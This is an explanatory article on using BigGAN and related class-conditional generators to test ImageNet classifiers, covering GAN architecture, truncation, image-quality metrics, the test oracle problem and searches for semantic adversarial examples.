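# Using BigGAN and other ImageNet image generators to study how classifiers decide

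## ImageNet classifiers and the BigGAN generator

BigGAN is a neural network that makes pictures of any of 1,000 kinds of object, including animals, vehicles and household things. *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (Brock, Donahue and Simonyan, 2018) presented it as an advance in making realistic images. Other researchers then used it to study image classifiers, which are networks that name the object in a photograph without giving a reason. To learn what a classifier's answer depends on, a researcher can change the picture and check whether the answer changes too. This is hard to do with photographs, since nobody can retake a picture of the same dog with longer fur. With an image generator, a researcher can make the picture again with one thing changed and the rest roughly the same.

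Most experiments that use BigGAN to study classifiers date from 2018 to 2023. BigGAN was the obvious ImageNet generator for anyone outside a large laboratory, because Brock and his co-authors at the AI laboratory DeepMind had published the trained networks. Training a comparable generator from scratch took between 128 and 512 cores of Google's specialised chips for a day or two. Newer generators, such as diffusion and flow models, have since surpassed BigGAN in picture quality.

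### The 1,000 classes and the classifier

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs organised by the nouns of WordNet, a database of English that groups synonyms and arranges them from general to specific. By August 2014 it held 14,197,122 images under 21,841 headings. Classifier research mostly uses a subset, the 1,000 classes of an annual competition. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, who ran the competition and describe it in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), chose the classes so that none is a subtype of another. For instance, the classes include 120 breeds of dog but no general "dog" class. The 2012 edition, which became the standard, has 1,281,167 training photographs (732 to 1,300 per class) and 50,000 validation photographs (50 per class).

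The way ImageNet was labelled affects what a classifier can learn from it. The organisers gathered candidate pictures from search engines and paid online workers to check whether each one contained a given object. The instructions encouraged workers to accept a picture even if it was cluttered, showed several objects, or had the object partly hidden. The labels are accurate in this sense, as the organisers found only five errors when they rechecked 1,500 test images. But each photograph has exactly one label, which indicates only that the object is somewhere in the picture. In the average class, a single object fills 35.8 percent of the image, leaving much of the frame for grass, water, hands and furniture. Ordinary training doesn't stop a classifier from using these to predict the label.

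The classifier itself takes the pixel values of an image $x$ and outputs 1,000 numbers, one per class. Its last layer computes a raw score $l_k$ for each class $k$, and a function named softmax converts the scores into confidences:

$$f_k(x) = \frac{\exp(l_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{1000} \exp(l_j)}$$

The classifier's confidences in the 1,000 classes are all positive and add up to 1, and its answer is the class with the highest confidence. Training adjusts the network's weights to raise its confidence in the labelled class across the training photographs. An ordinary ImageNet classifier has no output for "none of these", so a picture of something outside the 1,000 classes, or of nothing at all, still gets 1,000 confidences that add up to 1.

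A classifier has many layers between the input pixels and the output scores. A layer's activations are the numbers it outputs for one input. In image networks, these usually form a stack of grids, called channels, and each position in a grid corresponds to a region of the image.

### Generative adversarial networks

BigGAN belongs to a family of generators that Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator $G$ takes a list of random numbers $z$, the latent vector, and turns it into an image. The discriminator $D$ takes an image and outputs the probability that it is a real photograph from the training set. Goodfellow and his co-authors compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. Written out, the game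 is

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{data}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

The first term is large when $D$ gives real photographs a high probability, and the second is large when $D$ gives generated images a low one. Training alternates between changing the discriminator's weights to increase the sum and changing the generator's weights to decrease it. The generator never receives a photograph as input. It learns about dogs or fire engines only from the discriminator, through information about which small changes to its images would have raised $D$'s output.

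Goodfellow and colleagues proved that with unlimited capacity the game has a single best outcome, in which generated images follow exactly the same distribution as the data and $D$ outputs ½ for everything. BigGAN did not reach this outcome. Its training runs eventually collapsed, and image quality fell from its peak to its worst within a few hundred steps, so Brock and colleagues used copies of the networks saved before that point. They also found that the discriminator classified over 98 percent of the training photographs correctly but only 50 to 55 percent of the validation photographs, so it had memorised the training set. A generator that only reproduced training photographs would be useless for probing a classifier trained on the same ones, so they checked for copying by searching for the training images nearest to generated ones, both in raw pixels and in the internal features of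 two classifiers. The nearest matches were visibly different pictures.

A class-conditional GAN takes a second input, the class $y$ that the user wants drawn, so the image is $G(z, y)$. Feeding that image to a classifier gives the composite function at the centre of this line of research:

$$f(G(z, y))$$

Its inputs are a latent vector and a class, and its output is 1,000 confidences. Both networks are differentiable, which means that the chain rule of calculus carries a gradient backwards through the two of them in turn:

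$$\frac{\partial f_k}{\partial z} = \left(\frac{\partial G}{\partial z}\right)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial f_k}{\partial x}, \qquad x = G(z, y)$$

The right-hand factor shows how fast the confidence in class $k$ changes with each pixel. The left-hand factor converts these rates into a gradient with respect to the latent vector. GAN training uses the same calculation, since improving $G$ means differentiating $D(G(z))$. To study a classifier, a researcher replaces $D$ with $f$, freezes the weights of both networks, and computes the gradient with respect to $z$, the class information, or the activations at an intermediate layer of the generator. This gradient shows how to change the image so that the classifier's output changes.

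The user requests an image of class $y$, and the generator usually produces one. When it doesn't, the classifier may be right to disagree with $y$. In partly trained BigGANs, Brock and colleagues saw images of one class with properties of another, which they call class leakage.

### How BigGAN draws a picture

BigGAN builds on the ImageNet generator from *Self-Attention Generative Adversarial Networks* (Zhang, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018). Brock and colleagues made that generator larger, increased the number of images per training step from 256 to 2,048, and changed how the latent vector and the class enter the network. The version for 128×128-pixel images is the simplest to follow.

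The generator starts with a list $z$ of 120 numbers drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Each of the 1,000 classes $y$ has its own learned list of 128 numbers, the class embedding $c$. The network splits $z$ into six chunks of 20 numbers, $z_0$ to $z_5$, and joins each chunk to a copy of $c$. Each of the six resulting lists of 148 numbers goes to a different place in the network.

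The first list goes to a linear layer, which multiplies it by a matrix of weights and arranges the result in a 4×4 grid with 1,536 channels. Five residual blocks follow, each doubling the grid's height and width. In a residual block, convolutions (small filters, here 3×3, that slide over the grid) compute a change, which is added to a copy of the input carried around them by a shortcut path. An attention block sits between the fourth and fifth residual blocks. It lets each position draw on every other position in the grid, whereas a 3×3 filter combines only neighbouring ones. Zhang and colleagues had added attention to help with relations between distant parts of an image. A last convolution reduces the channels to three, for red, green and blue, and a squashing function keeps the values within the range of valid pixels.

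| Stage | Extra input | Output grid | Channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear layer | $z_0$ and $c$ | 4×4 | 1,536 |
| Block 1 | $z_1$ and $c$ | 8×8 | 1,536 |
| Block 2 | $z_2$ and $c$ | 16×16 | 768 |
| Block 3 | $z_3$ and $c$ | 32×32 | 384 |
| Block 4 | $z_4$ and $c$ | 64×64 | 192 |
| Attention block | none | 64×64 | 192 |
| Block 5 | $z_5$ and $c$ | 128×128 | 96 |
| Output layer | none | 128×128 | 3 |

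Larger images need more doublings. The 256-pixel version has six blocks and a latent vector of 140 numbers, and the 512-pixel version has seven blocks and 160 numbers.

In the blocks, the extra input acts through class-conditional batch normalisation. Ordinary batch normalisation rescales each channel to a standard mean and spread and then applies a learned gain and a learned bias, the same for every input. de Vries, Strub and colleagues (2017), in *Modulating early visual processing by language*, made the gain and bias depend on a second input. They were working on networks that answer questions about photographs, and the second input was the question. BigGAN uses the class embedding and a chunk of $z$ instead. For the activation $h_{k}$ at any position in channel $k$ of block $i$,

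$$h'_{k} = \gamma_k \, \frac{h_{k} - \mu_k}{\sqrt{\sigma_k^2 + \epsilon}} + \beta_k, \qquad \gamma = 1 + W_\gamma\,[c, z_i], \qquad \beta = W_\beta\,[c, z_i]$$

Here $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k^2$ are the channel's usual mean and variance, $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero, $[c, z_i]$ is the joined list of 148 numbers, and $W_\gamma$ and $W_\beta$ are learned matrices, separate for each normalisation layer. Block 3 receives 768 channels, so its first normalisation layer turns 148 numbers into 768 gains and 768 biases. As de Vries and colleagues point out, these can scale a channel up or down, negate it or shut it off, but they act on the whole grid at once. If a channel responds to fur, the gain can make the fur stronger everywhere, but it cannot by itself move the fur to the left, because position has to come from the grid that the earlier stages pass on.

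BigGAN can generate images with fixed values of $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k^2$, which makes it much better suited to controlled experiments. Some earlier GANs computed these statistics from the batch being generated, so each picture depended slightly on the others in its batch. Brock and colleagues instead ran the trained generator about 100 times on random inputs and stored the average statistics for later use. The same $z$ and $y$ then give the same picture every time, so any difference after an edit comes from the edit.

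The latent vector $z$ determines everything about an image apart from its class, but the effect of a given $z$ can depend on the class. When Brock and colleagues held $z$ fixed and moved gradually from one class embedding to another, the object's pose often stayed the same. In one of their sequences, though, the same $z$ gave a black-and-white picture for one class and a colour picture for another.

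### BigGAN-deep

The same paper describes a second model, BigGAN-deep, whose latent vector $z$ has 128 numbers for every output image size. Instead of splitting $z$, the network joins all of it to the 128-number class embedding and feeds the resulting 256 numbers to the linear layer and every block. BigGAN-deep has two blocks at each resolution, ten in total for 128-pixel images, and is four times as deep as BigGAN. Its 128-pixel generator still has fewer weights, 50.4 million against 70.4 million, because its blocks cut the number of channels to a quarter before the 3×3 convolutions.

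For image editing, how the two generators feed $z$ to their blocks matters more than how deep they are. In BigGAN, changing the chunk $z_3$ leaves everything up to the end of block 2 unchanged, whereas in BigGAN-deep, changing any number in $z$ alters the input of every stage from the linear layer onward.

### What happens when an early activation changes

Suppose a researcher changes the activations at some point inside the generator and lets the remaining layers finish the picture. Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020), in *GANSpace*, a study of how to control existing generators, write each BigGAN layer as a function of two things, the previous layer's output and the latent vector. The class vector is a further input, which they hold fixed. In the notation used above, with $a_i$ for the activations after block $i$ and $B_i$ for the block itself,

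$$a_i = B_i(a_{i-1};\, c,\, z_i)$$

If the researcher adds a change $\delta$ to the activations after block 2, the next block computes $B_3(a_2 + \delta;\, c,\, z_3)$. The change affects this block and all later blocks only through their first argument, because the other two arguments keep their original values.

If we replace the 16×16 activations of a husky picture with those from a goldfish picture, blocks 3, 4 and 5 still receive the husky's class embedding and latent chunks. They therefore apply husky gains and biases to channels that came from a goldfish, a combination that never occurred in training. The result may be a picture that no single pair of $z$ and $y$ would have produced. The same wiring also makes limited edits possible, because the later blocks keep supplying the original class and detail. A modest change to an early grid can therefore alter one aspect of the husky without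 changing its class.

Editing the generator's internal activations also allows far more kinds of change than editing its input. The 4×4 grid contains 24,576 activations. With the class fixed, only the 20 numbers of $z_0$ influence the grid, and they do so through a linear layer, so the unedited generator can vary it along at most 20 independent directions. An arbitrary change to the activations will almost certainly fall outside the space these directions span.

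Härkönen and colleagues used a gentler method that needs no retraining. They gave different layers different latent vectors, without editing the activations directly, so that an edit could apply to only a chosen range of layers. Broadly, they found that substitutions nearer the output change style but not content. They worked with the 512-pixel BigGAN-deep and judged its controls "more entangled" than those of StyleGAN, which is deliberately trained with this kind of mixing. BigGAN-deep had always received the same $z$ at every block. The procedure should work better on the original BigGAN, at least within one class, because the chunks of its latent vector are drawn independently at random. Replacing $z_4$ with the $z_4$ of another picture therefore still gives an ordinary latent vector.

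### Truncation

Most published BigGAN images were made by drawing $z$ from a narrower range than in training. Brock and colleagues found that this improves the images from a trained generator. They redrew any number in $z$ that was further from zero than a chosen threshold, repeating until the number fell within the threshold. A threshold of 2 affects about one number in twenty, and a threshold of 0.5 affects about three in five.

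They named this the truncation trick. Lowering the threshold makes individual images better but more alike, and at 0.04, the lowest setting they illustrate, the images of a class are close to a single typical image. Truncation doesn't work with every trained generator, and some of the larger ones produced garish, saturated artefacts. Adding a mild training penalty on similarity between filters in the same layer raised the share of models that work with truncation from 16 to 60 percent.

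Anyone who tests a classifier on BigGAN images has to choose a truncation threshold, and the choice affects the result. A low threshold produces clear images of easily recognizable objects, but few of the odd angles and partly hidden objects found in real photographs. Raising the threshold adds variety but also produces more malformed images, and a classifier's mistake on a malformed image is hard to blame on the classifier.

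### Inception Score and FID

Two numbers dominate the reporting of image quality in this literature, and both come from running an ImageNet classifier of the Inception family on the generated images. Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Techniques for Training GANs*, proposed the Inception Score. They reasoned that a good image should make the classifier confident in one class, and that a good set of images should cover many classes. With $p(y|x)$ for the classifier's confidences on image $x$ and $p(y)$ for their average over all generated images, the score is

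$$\text{IS} = \exp\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\; \text{KL}\big(p(y|x)\,\|\,p(y)\big)\Big)$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one distribution differs from another. Higher is better, and with 1,000 classes the score lies between 1 and 1,000.

Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, objected that the Inception Score involves no comparison with real photographs. Their alternative, the Fréchet Inception Distance or FID, uses the activations of the classifier's last pooling layer, close to its output. They compute the mean $m$ and covariance $C$ of those activations over 50,000 generated images, compute the same quantities $m_w$ and $C_w$ over the real ones, and measure the distance between the two, treating both as bell-shaped distributions:

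$$\text{FID} = \|m - m_w\|^2 + \text{Tr}\big(C + C_w - 2(C\,C_w)^{1/2}\big)$$

Lower is better. When they added noise, blur, black rectangles or swirls to images in increasing amounts, the FID rose steadily with the damage.

Before BigGAN, the best results on ImageNet at 128 pixels were an Inception Score of 52.52 and an FID of 18.65, both from Zhang and colleagues. Researchers can raise the Inception Score almost at will through truncation, so Brock and colleagues reported several settings. The table gives the results without truncation and at the threshold where the generator's Inception Score matches that of real validation photographs. That score is 166 at 128 pixels, 234 at 256 and 241 at 512.

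| Model (2018) | Pixels | No truncation: IS / FID | IS matched to real photographs: IS / FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN | 128 | 98.8 / 8.7 | 166.3 / 9.6 |
| BigGAN | 256 | 142.3 / 8.7 | 233.1 / 9.3 |
| BigGAN | 512 | 144.2 / 8.1 | 241.4 / 11.8 |
| BigGAN-deep | 128 | 124.5 / 5.7 | 166.5 / 7.4 |
| BigGAN-deep | 256 | 171.4 / 6.9 | 232.5 / 8.1 |
| BigGAN-deep | 512 | 152.8 / 7.5 | 241.5 / 11.5 |

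The improvement over earlier work is too large to be explained by measurement error. But matching the Inception Score of real photographs is a weaker achievement than it may seem. In *A Note on the Inception Score*, Barratt and Sharma (2018) started from random pixels, followed the classifier's gradient for 100 tiny steps per image, and reached a score of 986 out of 1,000 with images that showed no recognisable object. The score also barely measures variety within a class (a later survey, *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning* (2023), lists the same limitation), so a generator that drew only one flawless picture per class would score very high. The FID does penalise a lack of variety. When Brock and colleagues increased truncation until the 128-pixel BigGAN-deep reached its maximum Inception Score of 253, its FID worsened from 5.7 to 25.

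The Inception Score is itself computed with an ImageNet classifier, which further complicates its use in research on classifiers. A high score means that this classifier recognises the unedited images with confidence. This is useful because an edit that changes a classifier's answer is informative mainly when the original answer was right. But if classifiers in general rely on texture and make little use of shape, a generator with excellent textures and poor shapes could also score well.

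Averages over 1,000 classes also hide large differences between them. Brock and colleagues found dogs easy to generate, because they make up a large part of the dataset and breeds differ mostly in texture. Crowds and human faces in arbitrary positions came out badly. They are rarer in ImageNet, they depend on large-scale structure, and people notice small errors in faces that they would overlook in fur. The problem gets worse at higher resolutions, even with the attention block. Because a classifier's error on a BigGAN crowd may only reflect a badly generated image, errors on BigGAN dogs are more worth examining.

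## Why semantic changes are made with a class-conditional generator

### What counts as a semantic change

A semantic change to a picture is one that a person can describe in terms of objects and their properties, such as darkening the sky, lengthening an animal's fur or adding coffee to an empty mug. If a classifier stops labeling a picture "mug" when the coffee disappears, anyone who compares the two pictures can see that the label depended on the coffee.

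Pixel perturbations, the usual tool in research on classifier mistakes, don't make semantic changes. An optimiser adjusts each pixel separately by a small amount to make the classifier answer wrongly, and the added pattern looks like noise to a person. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, point out that such an attack reveals little about the network except that the attack works.

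Hand-coded corruptions, such as artificial fog, are easy to describe but apply the same formula to every picture. A simple fog overlay covers near and distant trees alike, although real fog hides the distant ones first. *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities* (Dunn, Hanu and colleagues, 2020) calls a change context-sensitive if it depends on the objects in the picture. Its example is a table that becomes longer because one connected patch of pixels gets darker. Usage isn't settled, though, and *Semantic Adversarial Examples* (Hosseini and Poovendran, 2018) applies the word "semantic" to photographs in which every pixel's hue shifts by the same amount, which is closer to artificial fog than to a longer table.

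A semantic change can also alter the true label, the class that people would give the image. Darkening the sky above a church and turning the church into a tower are equally easy to describe, but after the second change, a classifier that outputs "tower" is correct. A useful test therefore needs a change that people can describe and that doesn't alter the true label.

A change of colour can meet one of these two requirements without meeting the other. Hosseini and Poovendran assumed that people name things by shape more than by colour, so that a recoloured photograph keeps its label. This is reasonable for CIFAR-10, the small dataset they used, whose ten classes are broad, such as "ship", "frog" and "bird". But ImageNet has separate classes for the goldfinch, which is yellow and black, and the indigo bunting, which is blue. If a researcher recolours a goldfinch blue, many people will call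 it a bunting. The change is semantic, but it has probably changed the true label too, so a classifier that outputs "indigo bunting" has made no mistake. The true label depends only on what people see in the final image, not on the picture's origin as a goldfinch, and if people can't agree on a name, the image is useless as a test.

A change can also be too faint to see. Suppose a researcher edits a part of the generator that normally lengthens fur, but so weakly that nobody can tell the edited image from the original. The change isn't semantic, even if the researcher intended it to be, because nobody can describe it. The true label stays the same, but if the classifier's answer changes, the result is no easier to interpret than one from a pixel perturbation. Magnifying the difference may suggest that fur is involved, and the researcher can then repeat the test with visibly longer fur.

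### The test oracle problem

A new test image is useful only if the researcher knows its correct label. Software engineers call the difficulty of knowing the right output for a new input the test oracle problem. It is awkward for classifiers because people build them to label pictures that nobody has labelled yet. Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2021), in *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks*, state it formally. Let $O$ be an oracle that gives every image $x$ its true label, and let $\hat f(x)$ be the classifier's answer. A test image exposes a mistake if

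$$\hat f(x) \neq O(x)$$

Nobody can compute $O$, and asking people about every new image is expensive. The usual way round this is to start from an image whose label somebody has already checked, and to change it in a way that can't affect the label. This takes two functions. The perturbation function $t(x, p)$ produces a changed image from $x$ and some settings $p$. The similarity constraint $d(p)$ is a yes-or-no check on the settings, and it must satisfy

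$$d(p) = \text{yes} \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; O(t(x,p)) = O(x) \quad \text{for every image } x$$

Given such a pair, testing means searching for settings $p$ that pass the check and give $\hat f(t(x,p)) \neq O(x)$. Any such $p$ proves that the classifier made a mistake, because the true label is still $O(x)$. But if $d$ lets through even a few changes that alter the label, some of the supposed mistakes will be correct answers.

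Pixel tests use the simplest possible pair. The perturbation function is addition, $t(x,p) = x + p$, and the constraint limits the size of $p$:

$$\|p\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i p_i^2} \le \epsilon \qquad \text{or} \qquad \|p\|_\infty = \max_i |p_i| \le \epsilon$$

The $\ell_2$ norm measures the total change, and the $\ell_\infty$ norm measures the largest change to any single value. If the limit $\epsilon$ is small enough, the picture looks the same, so the label should stay the same. According to Dunn and his co-authors, typical limits on ImageNet are 3 for $\ell_2$ and 16/255 for $\ell_\infty$, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

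However, almost every semantic change exceeds the limit. Suppose the sky fills the top third of a 224×224 picture, which has 150,528 colour values. Darkening the sky by 0.1 changes 50,176 values by 0.1 each, and the $\ell_2$ norm of this change is about 22, seven times the limit. Raising the limit doesn't help, because a limit loose enough to allow the darker sky would also allow one object to be replaced with another. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) replaced the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, and the $\ell_2$ norm of that change was only 19.

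They also tested what happens when a classifier learns to ignore changes up to too high a limit. One classifier of handwritten digits came with a proof that, for 87 percent of test images, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel could alter its correct answer. One author redrew 50 digits by hand within this limit, trying to turn each into a different digit. The classifier agreed with human labellers on only 12 percent of the results. The proof was valid, but it assumed that the true label never changes within the limit.

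A better distance measure can't fully solve the problem. Tramèr et al. call a distance aligned with the oracle if every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. Anyone with such a distance and one labelled example of each class could label every new image correctly by copying the label of the nearest example. Building an aligned distance is therefore as hard as building a perfect classifier. A very narrow constraint, such as a pixel-norm bound with small $\epsilon$, can still be safe. But no simple formula will perfectly separate changes that keep the label from changes that don't, so larger changes require another source of labels.

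### Photographs, corruptions, renderings and cut-outs

New photographs are the most realistic source of new variation. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated ImageNet's original procedure with new pictures from Flickr in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*. Classifiers lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy on the resulting 10,000 photographs, known as ImageNet-V2, and the best classifier fell from 83 to 72 percent. This is strong evidence that the classifiers are fragile, but it doesn't identify which properties of the pictures caused the errors. The researchers concluded only that the new pictures were slightly harder, since they could recover the old accuracies almost exactly by selecting the easiest candidates. Other researchers selected difficult photographs for a dataset called ImageNet-A. The pictures in both datasets differ from one another in many ways at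 once, so no two are identical except for a single property such as the sky.

Corruption benchmarks pair existing photographs with altered copies, made by applying noise, blur, fog or a change of brightness at an exact strength. The correct label is rarely in doubt, but the formulas for these changes ignore what is in the picture. Dunn and colleagues point out that no such formula can turn snow into grass or make a dog stick out its tongue.

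Even a simple change to the whole image can cause many errors if someone searches for a version that fools the classifier. Hosseini and Poovendran tried up to 1,000 random shifts of hue and saturation on each CIFAR-10 photograph, stopping when the classifier got it wrong. Accuracy fell from 93.6 to 5.7 percent. A single random hue shift caused an error on only about 14 percent of the images. The low accuracy therefore shows that a harmful shift exists for nearly every image, which is a much weaker claim than that colour shifts usually cause errors.

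Rendered scenes give far more control. In *3DB*, Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021) describe a system that places a 3D model of an object in a virtual environment and varies its pose, size, texture and background. The label is known because the researcher chose the object. They tested ResNet-18, an ordinary ImageNet classifier, using 16 ImageNet classes and 408 backgrounds. Wrapping objects in animal skins made it fail on 90 to 95 percent of the images it had previously classified correctly. They also filled a mug with different mixtures of water, milk and coffee, and the classifier's prediction stayed the same across all the mixtures in only 20.7 percent of camera positions.

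To test whether results from rendered scenes carry over to real ones, Leclerc and his co-authors rebuilt some of their scenes in a physical studio and photographed them. In 85 percent of cases, the classifier was either right on both the rendering and the photograph or wrong on both. They had picked equal numbers of successes and failures for each object, so agreement would have been about 50 percent if the renderings had no predictive value. Agreement was lower for metal objects such as hammers. Some of the 3D models also represented their class poorly. For example, the classifier recognised the rendered mug on a plain white background only 13 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent for ImageNet's own photographs of mugs.

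Most of the work in rendering is getting the 3D models. Once the mug model was ready, the liquid experiment took one person less than a day. But someone has to find or scan an object for every class, which is far more work for ImageNet's 1,000 classes than for 16. Furry animals, which make up much of ImageNet, are also harder to model than bowls and hammers.

Cut-and-paste images are easier to make than generated ones. A researcher can move an object onto another background or paste a second object next to it. Both pieces are real photographs, but the combination may not look real. Leclerc and his co-authors note that swapped backgrounds and overlays tend to leave artefacts even when done carefully, so a classifier may be reacting to the cut edge. Pasting also can't change an object's pose or fur length, and the researcher must already have an idea of what to paste.

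| Source | Control over the change | Realism | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New photographs | Almost none | Complete | Collecting and labelling |
| Corruptions | Exact, but blind to content | Moderate | Very low |
| 3D rendering | Exact, for anything modelled | Good for simple materials | A model for every object |
| Cut-and-paste | Which pieces, and where | Real pieces, visible joins | Some manual work |
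| Class-conditional generator | Broad but indirect | Varies by class | Checking labels |

### What a class-conditional generator adds

A generator such as BigGAN has learned from photographs how fur, skies and walls vary, so nobody has to model that variation by hand. Many generators can do this, but a class-conditional one also largely removes the need to label the starting image. The researcher requests class $y$, receives $G(z,y)$, and assumes that $O(G(z,y)) = y$. With a generator that takes no class, someone would have to label each image or trust the classifier's first prediction, which is unsatisfactory when the classifier is being tested.

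The assumption that a generated image shows the requested class often fails. In the 2020 experiments of Dunn and colleagues, five people voted on whether unedited BigGAN-deep images showed the requested class. They rejected about 53 of every 192, or more than a quarter. The classifier had already assigned the requested class to every one of these images, so its agreement can't replace a human check. Editing an image can also make its label wrong, even if the label was right before the edit.

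BigGAN's classes are also the same 1,000 that ImageNet classifiers use, so a researcher can compare the requested class with the classifier's prediction directly. The classes match because both models are trained on the same photographs, so a bias in the dataset that misleads the classifier may also limit the generator. Dunn and colleagues suspected that BigGAN seldom generates lemons surrounded by leaves. If so, it is a poor tool for finding out how a classifier responds to such images.

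Every new $z$ gives a new picture, so the supply of starting images is unlimited. But GANs are known to drop modes, which means that they never produce some of the variety in their training data, however many samples are drawn. Dunn and his co-authors reply that a generator needs to cover only enough of the variety to reveal some faults. This is a fair defence of using BigGAN to find mistakes, but it doesn't show that a classifier with no mistakes on BigGAN images is reliable.

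The gradient through the classifier and the generator makes the search much faster. In the 2021 experiments, one test image took 0.8 minutes on average. The renderer that 3DB uses by default doesn't provide gradients, so its users try many combinations of settings instead. Renderers that provide gradients are uncommon and take a lot of work to write for a new kind of scene. However, following a gradient leads to whatever changes the classifier's answer most easily, which may mean producing a malformed picture or actually changing the object's class. Computing the gradient also requires access to the classifier's weights.

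Finally, a researcher can change the generator's internal activations as well as its input, which allows far more variety. In the oracle problem, the settings $p$ become a list of changes, one for each chosen layer, and $t$ adds them as the generator produces the image. But nothing identifies what each activation controls, and a small change to the activations may change the picture a lot or change its label.

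### The first step: searching over the generator's input

The earliest work of this kind left the activations alone and searched only for a suitable latent vector. Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, used a GAN with no class input. They also trained an inverter $I$, a network that takes a real image and estimates the latent vector that would reproduce it. They then looked for the nearest latent vector that changes the classifier's answer:

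$$z^* = \arg\min_{\tilde z} \|\tilde z - I(x)\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat f(G(\tilde z)) \neq \hat f(x)$$

The search drew 5,000 random vectors close to $I(x)$, fed the resulting images to the classifier, and widened the range slightly if none of them changed the classifier's prediction. This was slow, but it used no gradients, so it worked on any classifier, including random forests, which have none.

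The results were easy to interpret. On handwritten digits, fading the vertical stroke of a 5 made one network classify it as a 3. The researchers also trained a classifier to separate churches from towers in 64×64-pixel photographs. Their search changed its answer from "church" to "tower" by sharpening roofs, narrowing buildings and, in one case, replacing a tree with a tower. When a picture has a new tower, "tower" may well be the correct answer. The formula requires only that the classifier's answer change, and Zhao and his co-authors acknowledge assuming that a small move in $z$ keeps the class. Hosseini and Poovendran excluded these images from their definition for this reason.

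The same problem affects how to interpret the distances. More accurate digit classifiers needed larger moves, averaging 1.61 for a network with 98.7 percent accuracy and 1.24 for a random forest with 90.5 percent. Zhao and his co-authors proposed using this distance to compare classifiers without labelled data. The comparison may well be sound, but a perfect classifier would change its answer only when the digit itself had changed, so fewer of the images found this way are mistakes as classifiers improve.

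Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, dealt with this by using a class-conditional GAN and asking people to check the results. They defined an unrestricted adversarial example as any image that people can label and that the classifier labels differently, with no limit on its distance from an existing photograph. To find images of class $y$ that the classifier calls $k$, they held $y$ fixed and used gradients to reduce

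$$-\log f_k(G(z,y)) \;+\; \frac{\lambda_1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \max\big(|z_i - z_i^0| - \epsilon,\, 0\big) \;-\; \lambda_2 \log c_y(G(z,y))$$

Here $m$ is the length of the latent vector, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the balance between the terms. The term with $f_k$ rewards the wrong answer. The sum keeps $z$ near a random starting point $z^0$, since otherwise every search might end at the same picture. The term with $c_y$ uses a second classifier, trained alongside the generator, to keep the image recognisable as $y$.

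Five online workers then voted on each image and could mark it as showing nothing valid. Song and his co-authors first attacked two digit classifiers that came with proofs of resistance to small pixel changes. The classifiers got every image wrong, while the workers confirmed the intended digit in 86.6 and 88.8 percent of them. The rate varied by digit and was only 48 and 57 percent for the digit 1. These results are consistent with the proofs, which cover only small changes to existing images. In another experiment, two ordinarily trained networks were given worker-approved images that had fooled an adversarially trained classifier. They labelled 93 to 95 percent correctly, so the images were evidently good digits and most of the errors were specific to the classifier under attack.

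Song and his co-authors chose handwritten digits, house numbers and the sex of faces because workers could label them with little ambiguity. Almost all the early searches used small datasets like these rather than ImageNet, whose 120 dog breeds are harder to tell apart.

These searches also gave the researcher little control over what changed, because moving $z$ can alter shape, background and texture all at once. In *Generating Semantic Adversarial Examples via Feature Manipulation* (2020), Wang and colleagues sought more control by using a latent representation trained so that separate numbers set separate properties, such as the thickness of a digit's strokes or a facial expression, and changing only some of those numbers. This works for properties that the representation separates, but BigGAN's latent vector is not trained to separate properties.

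Dunn and colleagues argued in 2020 that a generator's input encodes only the coarsest features of the picture, and that finer ones can be changed only at later layers. This is true of a generator that receives $z$ only at the start, but less true of the original BigGAN. Each of its blocks receives a separate chunk of $z$, so a researcher could target finer features by changing only the last few chunks. However, each chunk affects the whole grid at once, so a researcher can't use it to change just one corner of the picture. An advantage of searching over $z$ is that the unedited generator could have produced every image the search finds. Editing the activations loses this guarantee but lets a researcher control where a change happens and how coarse it is.

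## What each generator layer controls

A researcher can change BigGAN's activations after any block, then run the remaining blocks to produce an image. Changes near the input tend to alter an object's shape and the layout of the scene, while changes near the output tend to alter texture and colour. A researcher can therefore choose how coarse or fine an edit will be before knowing exactly what it will do. However, much of the evidence for this ordering comes from people looking at a few pictures, and the best measurements come from a generator other than BigGAN.

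### From the latent vector to the pixels

A generator with $n$ blocks is a chain of functions, in which each block takes the previous block's activations as input:

$$g = g_n \circ g_{n-1} \circ \dots \circ g_1$$

The first block, $g_1$, acts on the latent vector, and the last, $g_n$, outputs the image. BigGAN's blocks also receive the class embedding and numbers from $z$. A layer edit leaves these inputs alone, so the notation treats them as a fixed part of each function. Dunn and colleagues define a layer edit as adding an array of numbers $p_i$ to a block's output:

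$$g_i'(a) = g_i(a) + p_i$$

If the researcher allows an edit after every block and another at the input, the edited generator is

$$g'(z;\, p_0, \dots, p_n) = (g_n' \circ \dots \circ g_1')(z + p_0)$$

When every $p_i$ is zero, this gives the original image. To edit only the early blocks, the researcher keeps the later $p_i$ at zero.

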